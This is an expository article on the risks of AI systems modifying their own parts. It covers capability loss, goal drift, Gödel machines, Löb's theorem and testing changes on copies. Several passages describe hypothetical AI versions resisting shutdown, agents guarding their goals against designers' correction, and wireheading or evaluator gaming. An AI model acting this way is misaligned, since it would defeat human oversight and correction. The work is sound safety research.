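# The risks of an AI system replacing its own parts while it runs: loss of intelligence, changed goals and system failure

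## What it means for an AI to replace its own parts, and three ways it can go wrong

Self-modification is a system's deliberate change to any part of itself that shapes its later behaviour. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) begin *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* with Alan Turing's 1947 remark about "letting the machine alter its own instructions" so that it could learn from experience. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could rewrite and test its own problem-solving rules. A person still had to read what Eurisko produced and discard the useless rules. According to Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, today's systems also lack a reliable internal way to judge what they produce.

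Programmers can still remove a bad update from an ordinary program because the update doesn't affect their own abilities. But a self-modifying AI relies on its own parts to judge whether a change helped, to prefer one result over another and to correct mistakes, and it may be changing those same parts. A bad change can make the system less capable, give it different goals or stop it working, and any of these can also damage its ability to return to an earlier version. Some researchers want proof of safety before any change, some expect a capable AI to test its changes and undo the bad ones, and others think the danger will deter AIs from changing themselves at all.

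### The parts of a system and who changes them

Most AI agents of 2026 consist of a large language model with a program around it. Ren and colleagues write such an agent at time t as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the trained neural network that determine what it does. Σ stands for everything built around the network, and it breaks down further into (p, m, T, g):

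- p, the prompts: standing instructions that the model receives every time it runs, sometimes including a description of its own character;
- m, the memory: notes and records that persist from one task to the next, with the rules for storing and finding them;
- T, the tools: a web browser, say, or a program for running code;
- g, the control logic, which decides when to call the model, what to do with its output and when to try again.

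The ordinary program that holds the last three together and gives the model a working routine is the agent code.

Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude from the pair the temporary state of a task in progress, such as a half-finished plan or the conversation so far. An agent that revises its plan halfway through a job has not modified itself, because the revision disappears when the job ends, but it does modify itself if it writes the lesson into its memory. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, similarly define a self-evolving agent as an AI agent that updates its own weights, memory, prompts, tools or code from its own experience. The update must have a lasting effect on how the agent acts, and the agent must start at least some of the exploring or learning itself.

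Agents routinely change their memory, and some also rewrite their prompts and tools. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and Thomas describe a coding agent that Prime Intellect released in August 2026. They object to designs in which engineers set the prompts, skills, memory and helper agents once and the agent never adapts them to what it learns, and they present Prime Agent as self-improving. Prime Intellect has run it on Anthropic's model Opus 5, so the agent cannot change the weights of the model it runs on.

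Agent code is a harder case because the program that improves an agent is usually separate from the agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers many algorithms that search for better prompts, and notes that human researchers write the code for these algorithms, which does not change while the agent learns. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code but gets its instructions on where to improve from a step that people wrote and the agent cannot change. The new system puts a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the changes, in one editable program, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself. It can alter prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the language model.

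Zhang and colleagues did not let the system alter the evaluator that judges whether a change was good, the task data, the underlying language model or the number of rounds. In their main experiments, they also fixed the rule that picks which version to develop next. They say they did this for safety, to stop the system from gaming its own scores, and to keep runs comparable. They add that every working system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware.

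In most cases the developer still sets a model's weights, by training the model and freezing it before release. An agent may influence its weights indirectly, by producing records that a training procedure learns from, but the procedure makes the updates. In a more direct approach, Fan and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session in which it could write new values. They ruled out all the usual training methods, so every new value had to come from the model's own reasoning. They also blocked edits to the layers where text enters and leaves the network.

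For each kind of part, researchers had shown by late 2026 that some AI system could change it, though usually the system did not judge the changes itself. Wen (2026) concludes in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making later ones, but that unrestricted self-improvement has not been established. Gao and colleagues call full self-evolution without people an aspiration.

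### Changing the running system or building a successor

A system can make the same modification in two ways. An in-place change alters the running system, as when an agent edits a prompt file it will load a minute later or deletes a memory it would otherwise have consulted. Alternatively, the system can build or train a separate new version, called a successor, and then hand over to it. Either method can be used for small or large changes. For example, a system can add a new planning routine to the running program or to a copy of it.

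AI systems usually change their memory in place, but the research systems that change code and weights work on copies. In *Hyperagents*, a version writes a modified version of itself, an outside program tests the new version, and both are kept in an archive of earlier versions. Fan and colleagues' system also edits a copy, though the process looks more like in-place change. The model that does the editing keeps its own weights unchanged for the whole session and edits a separate set, which it can try out on practice problems. If it submits the edit, the edited model replaces the one in use. The next session starts again from the original weights, so the original model makes every edit.

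There is a trade-off between changing running code and working on a copy. A system that changes its running code depends on that code while changing it, so an error may halt the system before it can correct anything. In the simplest case, it overwrites an instruction that the processor is about to execute. A system that works on a copy avoids this, but the copy eventually has to take over. If the old version shuts down before the new one starts, it can't stop the new version if something is wrong. If both run for a time, there are two systems of similar ability, and one has to be shut down. The new version may resist shutdown when the old one finds fault with it, or the old version may refuse to shut down after the new one has passed every test. If their goals differ even slightly, each has a reason to prevent the other from being left in control.

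With a copy, the old version also faces a problem that its human makers know well. It has to find out whether the new version is more capable, whether it has rare, hidden faults and whether it will pursue the right goals. This becomes harder for the old version as the new one improves.

The risk of conflict between versions depends on who controls the switch from one to the next. Conflict requires versions that aim to keep running, or to achieve something that needs them to run, and that can act on that aim. In *Hyperagents*, neither version can fight the switch, because a program outside their control picks which ones to run and imposes a time limit. For systems built like that, the realistic danger is a version that does not work. Conflict becomes a serious possibility once a system controls the machines it runs on, or the outer program that starts and stops it.

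A system can also reduce the risk of a halt by changing only its outlying parts, such as by adding tools or notes, and leaving its core alone. However, it then misses any gains a better core would have brought.

### Three failures

Capability loss is a drop in what the system can do after a change. It may show at once in the task the change targeted, or later in some ability nobody was thinking about. For example, an assistant that has learned to write shorter letters but now leaves out the date has a small capability loss.

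Goal change is a shift in what the system pursues, intended or not. It is easiest to see when a prompt states the goal, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. Goals that training has left in the weights have no such text. Less obviously, a goal can also change when the wording stays the same but the system starts to interpret it differently. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) explains that an edit to an agent's self-description alters its instruction, while an edit to the weights alters "the interpreter of the instruction". For example, an agent told to "keep customers satisfied" may go on repeating those words after a change leads it to count a customer who never writes back as satisfied.

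Loss of capability and changed goals can look alike from outside. If an assistant stops checking invoices, it may have lost the skill or it may no longer aim for accuracy. The two failures differ in how the assistant responds when someone points out the missing checks. If it has lost the skill, it will try to do them, probably badly.

System failure is a change after which the system stops running or can no longer change itself. A system may keep answering questions well for months after its updater, the part that makes and installs changes, has broken. But it has failed as a self-modifying system, and it will keep any faults it has until someone else removes them.

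### What a system needs in order to step back

Stepping back means returning to an earlier working version after a harmful change. A system can do this by itself only if it still runs, it can detect the fault, its current goals favour going back, and it has both an intact earlier version and an intact means of restoring it.

| | Still runs | Can notice the fault | Still wants to undo it | Can restore an earlier version |
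|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability loss | Yes | Not if the loss reaches its judgement | Yes, once it notices | Not if the loss reaches the skills that restoring takes |
| Goal change | Yes | It may see a change but no longer counts it as a fault | No | Yes, but has no reason to |
| System failure: it stops | No | No | No | Only with outside help |
| System failure: it cannot change itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

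A system's goals can change without any of its machinery breaking. The system may have a perfect copy of its former self on disk, a working updater and a full record of what it changed, and still not restore the copy, because it judges the old version faulty by its present goals. This makes goal change more serious than a loss of capability that leaves the system's judgement and ability to repair itself intact.

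The last condition also requires more than keeping a backup file. Tallam divides an agent into five layers: the original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, its self-description, its memory and any weight changes it makes to itself. Changes in one layer spread to others. Suppose an agent edits its self-description to favour quick decisions, works and stores memories that way for a month, and then restores the old self-description. The memories it selected while favouring quick decisions remain. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem. An "earlier version" is intact only if it covers every part the change has since reached, and the change reaches more parts the longer it is left in place.

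Tallam compares the layers by scoring how hard each one is to govern, using the formula g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + ε). Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest, r is how reversible it is and o is how easy it is to observe, all on a scale up to 1, while ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With Tallam's illustrative values and ε = 0.05, self-description scores only 0.02 because anyone can read and restore it, even though it changes constantly. Memory scores 0.61 and self-made weight changes score 0.90. Tallam chose the values by judgement, and the reversibility of 0.10 for weights looks too low, since a saved file restores the old weights exactly. The value makes more sense for an agent that kept no such file, or whose memory has since filled up with the altered model's work. The high score for memory is the more useful warning, because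 agents change their memory more freely than any other layer.

An engineer with a backup can restore a system that meets none of the four conditions, if the engineer notices the fault and the system does not interfere.

### One small error in three parts

A hypothetical AI assistant plans deliveries for a chain of bakeries. It has a planner, which draws up the drivers' routes, an evaluator, which calculates each week how late the deliveries were, and an updater, which installs new parts and saves the old ones. In this design, the assistant's goal is whatever the evaluator scores well. Over a few months, the assistant replaces all three parts, and each new part makes the common programming mistake of reading a blank field as a zero.

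First, the updater replaces the planner. Some shops have never said how long unloading takes, and the new planner treats the blank as zero minutes. Suppose a driver has eight stops, and three of them have no unloading time listed but take twenty minutes each. The driver finishes an hour late. At the end of the week, the evaluator compares the figures with last month's and finds them much worse, so the updater puts the old planner back. This failure is a capability loss. It gives the bakeries one bad week, and all four conditions for stepping back hold throughout.

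Now suppose that the planner is sound and the assistant replaces its evaluator. Drivers are meant to report how late each delivery was, but some forget. The new evaluator counts a missing report as zero minutes late. Two planners each handle ten deliveries. Under the first, every driver reports and every delivery is 6 minutes late. Under the second, four deliveries are reported as 14 minutes late and six go unreported. A sound evaluator would ignore the missing reports and give the second planner an average of 14. The new one divides 56 minutes by ten deliveries, gets 5.6, and scores the second planner as better than the first, which averages 6.

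From then on the assistant favours planners whose drivers report less. A planner that sends drivers through areas without a phone signal will score well, and so will one that drops the reminder to file a report. Nobody has written a new goal, but the assistant now pursues few recorded minutes of lateness instead of punctual deliveries. It runs smoothly, its updater works and the old evaluator is still saved on the disk. The fault goes undetected because the evaluator is the part that should detect it. Telling the assistant about the problem would not help much. If it compares the two evaluators by the results each leads to, it scores those results with the new one, so going back looks like a loss. The error also removes the earlier protection against bad planners, since the new evaluator can give a bad planner a good score.

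In the third case, the planner and evaluator are sound and the assistant replaces its updater. The updater reads the size of each file from a list and copies that many bytes. If a size is missing, the new updater copies nothing. It passes its trial because the trial files all have their sizes listed, and it causes no problems for weeks. Then the assistant decides to install a better planner, whose size is missing from the list. The updater saves an empty file as the backup of the existing planner and installs another empty file as the new one. If the assistant cannot start without a planner, it stops there. If the rest of it keeps running, the evaluator detects that no deliveries are going out and the assistant orders a return to the previous version, but the updater restores the empty backup. An old copy of the updater may still exist, but the assistant cannot reinstall it because only the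 updater can install parts, and the current one is faulty.

These three outcomes are easy to tell apart in a system built from separate modules, but a language model isn't built that way. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, one model with a single set of weights diagnosed the failures, wrote the edit and decided whether to submit it. A lasting change to those weights could affect planning, judging and repairing at once, and the location of the edit would do little to show which of them it had damaged. Their set-up limits the danger by leaving the editing model unchanged and, in the later sessions, by having an outside program test each edit on problems the model could not see. Each precaution depends on a component that the edit cannot change, the editing model in the first case and the outside program in the second.

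## The view that changes must be proved safe in advance

The safeguards in Fan and colleagues' system work because each edit leaves some component unchanged. A system that can change every part of itself has no such component to rely on, so some researchers would let it make a change only after proving that the change is safe. They worry most about goal change, because a system cannot correct its mistakes by trial and error if its new goals give it no reason to undo them.

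### Being right without trial and error

Supporters of this view say that such a system needs zero-shot reasoning, the ability to do something new and complicated correctly at the first attempt and to know how far to trust the result. People rarely manage this. They usually get new software and rockets to work only after several failures, and less familiar tasks take more attempts. Mathematics is the main exception, because a mathematician can be almost certain of a proof that a computer has checked, however original the argument. Engineers can check some properties of programs and computer chips in the same way, and Intel adopted such methods after selling Pentium processors that made errors in division.

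Supporters of this view argue that extra care is a poor substitute for proof, because a reviewer who checks a plan ten times has the same blind spots each time, and one missed flaw is enough to make a plan with many parts fail. A proof that covers every case doesn't rely on anyone having thought of each one. Supporters accept that people may manage without such proofs while an AI improves slowly and they check its work. They want proofs for an AI that improves itself many times with nobody checking, and whose successors build their own successors.

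A thought experiment from online debates about AI safety applies the same argument to a human being. Suppose scientists copy a researcher's brain into software, and the emulated researcher tries to make himself superintelligent while keeping his values. He needs billions of changes, most of them small, and has only careful human reasoning to tell him which are safe. Its proponents expect one of two outcomes. He may go ahead and end up with very different values, or stop functioning. Or he may work out how sure he has to be of each change, realise that ordinary reasoning can't make him that sure, and leave most of the changes unmade. Because he starts with human values and wants to keep them, the danger in this example comes from the changes themselves.

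### The arithmetic of many small changes

If each change independently has probability p of keeping the goals intact, the probability that all n changes do so is pⁿ.

| Chance that one change keeps the goals intact | Chance that 1,000 changes all do | Chance that 1,000,000 changes all do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | practically 0 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

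To have a 99% chance of keeping his values through a billion changes, the emulated researcher would need a failure rate of at most about one in 100 billion per change, and nobody reasons that reliably about a brain.

The multiplication holds even without independence if p is the chance that a change keeps the goals intact given that all the earlier ones did. But nobody knows that figure. At best, someone might estimate the average failure rate over many changes, which isn't enough to work out how many systems keep their goals. Suppose 1,000 systems each make 1,000 changes, and one change in 1,000 fails on average. If every system has exactly one failure, none keeps its goals. If all the failures happen in one system, the other 999 keep theirs. With an average of one failure in 10,000, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes without a failure is at least 0.90, however the failures are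 connected.

In practice the failures are probably connected, because one evaluator judges all the changes. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the evaluator is sound and stops every bad change, and a 1% chance that it has a blind spot and one change in ten alters the goals. The average failure rate is again one in 1,000, but the system now gets through 1,000 changes with probability 0.99, compared with 0.37 if the failures were independent. If the blind spot exists, however, the goals are almost certain to change, and asking the same evaluator again won't help. Lu (2026) shows in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that when a single check errs at most a third of the time, a majority vote of N independent checks errs with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 83 checks bring the error below 1%. This result doesn't cover repeated calls to judges that tend to make the same mistakes,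 because those checks aren't independent.

The failure rate may also change as the system does. If it starts at one in 10,000 and doubles every hundred changes because the system's judgement is getting worse, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes falls from 0.90 to less than one in 10,000. If it halves every hundred changes because the judgement is improving, the chance stays at about 0.98 however many changes follow. Supporters of the argument from arithmetic therefore assume, but seldom state, that a system doesn't get better at judging changes fast enough to offset their number. They also treat goals as either intact or lost, though a small shift might be harmless or a later change might reverse it.

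### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a system that meets the demand for proof in full. It may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. (The Darwin Gödel Machine borrows the name and replaces the proofs with tests.)

The machine's program, p, has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm and doesn't have to be a good one. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites. The machine's goal is a utility function u, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

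u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the complete state of the machine (including its program), Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each step, and T is the machine's last step.

The searcher reasons from a list of axioms that the designer writes into the program. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the state s;
- the cost of each instruction and the reward for each kind of event;
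- whatever the designer knows about the environment;
- the rules of arithmetic and probability;
- the machine's starting state, including the program p itself;
- the utility function.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own code.

The searcher then runs many small programs that write proofs, giving more time to those it rates as more promising. They can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines or recording part of the machine's current state, so an invalid step can't get in. Along with the proof, the searcher prepares a program called *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite. It is looking for a proof of one particular theorem about a time t₁ in the near future:

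u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

If the machine finds the proof before t₁, it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ and hands control to *switchprog*. Otherwise the switchbit stays at 0, and the machine keeps its program and goes on searching.

The right-hand side of the theorem is the value of continuing to search, which includes any better rewrites that the searcher would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one unit of reward per step. It has found a rewrite that takes 10 steps to install and then earns two units per step, but erases the proof searcher. Installing it would bring 990 × 2 = 1,980 units. If the machine instead searches for another 200 steps, it will find a rewrite that earns three units per step and also takes 10 steps to install. Waiting brings 200 + 790 × 3 = 2,570 units, so the theorem is false for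 the first rewrite, even though that rewrite would double the reward per step. If the first rewrite left the searcher in place, the machine could install it, earn two units per step during the 200 steps of searching and then install the better one. The total would be 200 × 2 + 780 × 3 = 2,740 units, so rewriting immediately would be better than waiting. The machine doesn't have to calculate these totals, as long as it can prove which is larger.

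This is why Schmidhuber can call every rewrite the machine makes globally optimal. If the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite is worth more, under the given utility function, than waiting for any alternative. The value of making the rewrite includes everything the rewritten machine later does, so the proof also covers the later rewrites that this one makes possible.

The design guards against unintended goal change because the machine may replace its utility function only if the old function rates the replacement as better. It protects intelligence only to the extent that intelligence brings reward. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, after validly proving that this is the right thing to do. It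 would then lose most of its abilities and could no longer change itself.

The machine also has to pass up any improvement that it can't prove. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They construct a program that runs the check on itself, then fails its task if the check accepts it and succeeds if the check rejects it. A check that demands a proof in a sound system never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Missed improvements slow the system down but don't make it dangerous, and Schmidhuber wasn't concerned about them, since people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either.

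### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The machine can directly work out the effects of some rewrites, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine. Proving the value of a new proof searcher is much harder, because that value depends on what the searcher will go on to prove and do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) discuss this in *Understanding Trust* as the Vingean principle, which they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. An agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its specific actions. It therefore needs a general argument, such as that the successor acts only on what it has proved, that what it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe.

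In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that an agent can't in general complete this argument if the successor uses the same proof system. The trouble lies in the claim that whatever the successor proves is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, which holds for any proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic,

if the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then the system proves P.

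Suppose the bakery assistant acts only when it has proved an action safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor by the general argument, it must prove that every provably safe action is safe. One possible action is sending out a van with failed brakes. If the assistant can prove "if it is provable that sending out this van is safe, then it is safe", then by Löb's theorem it can also prove that sending out the van is safe. The same holds for every other action, so an assistant that could prove its own proof system trustworthy could prove any action safe. If its axioms are true, it can't do this, so it can't approve the successor this way, even if the two differ only in a trivial detail.

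The successor may still be safe, and the assistant's makers might easily prove it by reasoning in a stronger system. An agent can likewise prove that a proof system weaker than its own is trustworthy, and so approve a successor that uses it. But then each version has to use a weaker proof system than the version before it, even though the changes are meant to make the agent more intelligent.

### What later work resolved

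Several researchers found ways around the obstacle by restricting the agent or its surroundings. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extends an earlier result that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove that their environment has certain convenient properties. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the logic of belief until Löb's theorem no longer follows. The agents it describes need strong evidence for each belief and don't always know whether they know something.

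Demski and colleagues dropped the requirement that an agent act only on proof. They built on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, and they asked whether such an agent would ever prefer to modify itself. If it wouldn't, its properties "tile", meaning that they repeat from one moment to the next like tiles on a floor.

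An agent that settles its response to every possible situation in one calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the world rewards it only for how it behaves. But such an agent makes no later decisions, so it never has to trust a later version of itself. Demski and colleagues therefore also studied an agent that decides each case as it comes, knowing that its later decisions will follow the same rule but not what they will be. This agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself, but only under much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to just one situation and may not trigger another self-modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choices as accurately as if it already knew them, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. According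 to the follow-up *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, any error in that estimate carries over in full to the conclusion.

Demski and colleagues call their results sketches, and they still lack a theory of how an agent with limited time to think should judge its own future reasoning. Their theorems are also about motives, giving conditions under which an agent has no wish to change itself. Such an agent can still damage its goals by accident while trying to become faster.

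People also disagree about how much the obstacle matters in practice. Critics point out that programmers regularly prove useful facts about programs, although no method works for every program. An AI could do the same by choosing changes it can check. It might, for example, sort all possible situations into a finite number of groups and verify every move between them. Defenders reply that this works for a change the system can follow in detail, but that the first AI in a long line can't follow the design of the millionth and has to rely on the general argument that each version will build only safe successors. The critics seem right about the changes present systems make, which are few and mostly small enough to inspect. The defenders' case concerns an AI that no longer needs people to approve its successors.

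### What a proof depends on

A proof about an ordinary program starts from code whose meaning is known exactly. When Fan and colleagues' model edits its own weights, it has the exact numbers but not a statement of what goals they produce. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical difficulty is getting both a suitable model of a complex learning system and a proof about changes to it. AI systems that are better at finding proofs will help with the second task, but they will still need a statement of what to prove.

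A wrongly stated goal can be worse than no stated goal. Suppose the bakery assistant were a Gödel machine, and its designer had written the faulty evaluator's rule into the utility function, so that a missing report counts as zero minutes late. The machine would search for rewrites that lead drivers to report less, and it would correctly prove that each one raises its utility. The protection against goal change would preserve this faulty rule as well as it would a correct one, because the machine would judge any repair by the old rule and reject it as worse.

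Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, lists further weak points. The software that checks the proofs may be defective, the logic may be inconsistent, and the people or AIs who run the process may make mistakes, as he says people did before the failed first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. He considers the Löb obstacle just one more reason proofs can't be completely reliable, and thinks researchers have given it too much attention. He still wants proofs where they are feasible, together with tests and checks on the running system.

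These weaknesses affect the earlier arithmetic. All the proofs rest on the same axioms, so if the axioms have a 95% chance of being true and everything else works perfectly, the chance that every proof holds is about 95%, whether there are a thousand proofs or a million. The best argument for proof is that it replaces many small risks with one shared risk that doesn't grow with the number of changes. But if the axioms are wrong, the machine may never find out, since it uses them to judge everything else.

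Recent work brings proof closer to language models but doesn't remove this dependence. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a self-improvement scheme for these models and shows that the Gödel machine's guarantee of optimality also applies to it. Someone outside the system has to supply the axioms and the utility function, which the program can read but not change. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code while it proves theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A program that the agent can't edit rechecks every proof, ignoring the agent's reports of success, and rejects any proof with an unproved step. However, the agent's theorems are about mathematics, not the safety of its rewrites.

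Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. Their system compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh test cases and adopts it only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough, with stronger evidence required at each attempt. If the designer allows a 5% risk of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement, the first test may use up 2.5 percentage points of it, the second about 0.8, and the k-th 5/[k(k + 1)]. These amounts never add up to more than 5, so the total risk stays within the limit however many tests are run, even if the tests aren't independent.

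The amount of testing needed to meet the rising standard grows slowly with the number of attempts. Suppose a change raises the average score by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 236,000 test cases are enough to give it a 90% chance of acceptance at the first attempt, and about 631,000 at the thousandth. Loose testing is much less reliable. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a system that adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation over 40 rounds and adopted a change after a quick check on eight tasks. In 76.5% of the runs, the system accepted at least one change that brought no improvement.

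A strict test that measures the wrong thing doesn't help either, as Moser and colleagues show with an example that involves no trickery. A system solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0 out of 10. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates its score has risen to 5, but it can now do only five of the tasks. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. A changed goal may be harder to find, because a system that behaves differently in one case in a million has almost the same average score as before.

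Wu and colleagues' guarantee also requires that no change can alter the evaluator, access to test data or the record of how much risk the system has already used. They require a separate argument that the new arrangement is valid if any of these is changed.

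## The view that a capable AI can test changes and undo the bad ones

Other researchers think a capable AI can manage without proofs. They expect it to make a bad change now and then, notice the results and go back to the earlier version, much as a programmer does. This works only if the AI wants to keep its present goals and can recognise when a change has harmed them or its abilities.

### Why an AI would protect its goals

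An AI that judges a proposed change by its current goals has a reason to keep those goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, notes that the effects of self-modification last. A system that makes its algorithms faster will do better from then on, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But if the change also shifts its goals slightly, the system will behave badly, by its current goals, for the rest of its existence. His example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, and it then destroys what it used to value.

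Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself closely before it changes anything. If its designers left its goals implicit in an algorithm, he expects it to write them out so that the changes later versions make will serve the same goals.

Omohundro allows three exceptions in which a system might choose to change its own utility function. Its goal might be about the function itself, such as keeping the stored function at zero for as long as possible. It might save storage by deleting parts of a very large utility function that it never expects to use. Or it might deter an enemy by giving itself a real desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and letting the enemy see this. Omohundro thinks the first two are unlikely to matter much. Deterrence, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more troublesome because the agent changes its goals after reasoning correctly from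 the ones it has.

### When the option to self-modify is harmless

Omohundro assumes that the system predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the prediction by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when either assumption fails. At every step, the agent in their model chooses what to do in the world and can make any change to either its utility function or its rule for selecting actions, which takes effect from the next step. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but a guarantee for this agent therefore also covers less capable ones.

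The agent values an action by the formula

value = E[ utility of this step + γ × value of what follows ]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The formula doesn't settle which utility function scores the later steps, or whose behaviour the agent predicts when it looks ahead. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that differ on these points:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
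- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its current utility function and predicts the behaviour of the agent it would become.

They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. Suppose good play earns 0.6 per step on average, careless play earns 0.1, and γ is 0.9. A constant amount per step is then worth ten times that amount in total, so playing well forever is worth 6. Each agent can play a good move now and either keep its utility function or replace it.

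| Agent | Value of leaving the utility function alone | Value of replacing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | May do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | Leaves it alone |

The hedonistic agent can change its goal so that every outcome scores 1, and it counts those future scores as real gains. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can't rate any other plan higher, since this one earns the highest possible score at every step. After the change, how the agent plays no longer affects its score. In the worst case, it acts only to survive and keep receiving its scores, and people may have trouble stopping it.

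The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options because it assumes that it will keep playing well. It doesn't aim to harm itself, but it has no reason to avoid doing so, and it may damage its own circuits as easily as a Mars rover might drive into a rock. Designers can accidentally build such an agent if they assume that its actions affect only the outside world.

The realistic agent predicts that its future self would play carelessly, and it still values winning. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing the best actions by its original utility function, every later version of it will too. Suppose it adopted a new rule that responded badly to some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, adopting that rule would have a lower expected value than keeping the old one, so an agent that chooses the best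 action would have kept the old one. The same reasoning applies at every later step. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that such an agent has at least one best plan without self-modification. The new theorem covers all its best plans, including those it picks by breaking ties at random.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that letting an agent modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. They admit that the good performance of such an agent is nearly tautological, since its value function measures exactly the performance they want. The theorem is most useful for showing what designers must get right.

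The guarantee also requires the agent to know what each modification will do and to choose perfectly. It covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later version may still act badly in others. Like a Gödel machine, the agent will protect a faulty utility function, even against its designers' attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn its values gradually, it may prefer to modify itself to stop learning.

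A realistic agent that misjudges a change and ends up with different goals will protect its new goals too, so the theorem supports testing changes before they take effect much more than it supports fixing them afterwards.

### Trying changes on a copy

In a debate among AI safety researchers, supporters of testing questioned whether powerful AI systems will explicitly maximise a utility function. In a system that does, a small error in the function might redirect all of its behaviour. They expect less tightly organised systems, in which a faulty component usually lowers performance without drastically changing behaviour. For example, OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing a team video game, still did relatively well when a bug penalised its players for reaching level 25. An AI that has become slightly worse in this way should still be competent enough to notice and undo the change. Supporters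 accept that this would fail if the change drastically altered the AI's behaviour.

They also expect a capable AI to be careful. If it understands how its parts fit together, it will realise that changing one might impair its ability to fix mistakes. It can make the change in a copy of itself, keep the copy in a sandbox (a closed environment where it can do little harm) and test it on problems where the change might help and others where it might hurt. Supporters compare the AI to a person with a tool for modifying human beings. Someone who understood the tool reasonably well and could test changes before committing to them would probably manage an improvement, and an AI can experiment on copies of itself far more easily.

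Critics reply that this depends on the tool. They might use one with a dial for intelligence, though even that could have side effects, such as a higher risk of brain cancer. They wouldn't trust themselves with one that let them write rules for moving cells around the body, because they couldn't foresee the consequences. Supporters say that a sensible person would leave such a tool alone or do a lot of research first.

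The critics' other examples concern changes to the machinery that judges changes. They mention Eurisko, which sometimes disabled itself until its programmer restarted it. They also worry that a system may work only because two faults cancel out. Suppose the bakery assistant's evaluator gives the best planner the lowest score because of a mistaken minus sign, and the assistant's updater mistakenly installs whichever planner scores lowest. Together they select the best planner. If the assistant corrects only the evaluator, the updater will install the worst one.

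Supporters answer that anyone would notice so large an effect immediately, and would either restore both faults or find the remaining one. This is convincing if the old version tests the change on a copy, since it will detect that deliveries are going wrong. It is less convincing if the system changes itself in place. If the updater also decides whether to restore the old evaluator by choosing the option with the lower score, it will choose the one that leads to worse deliveries.

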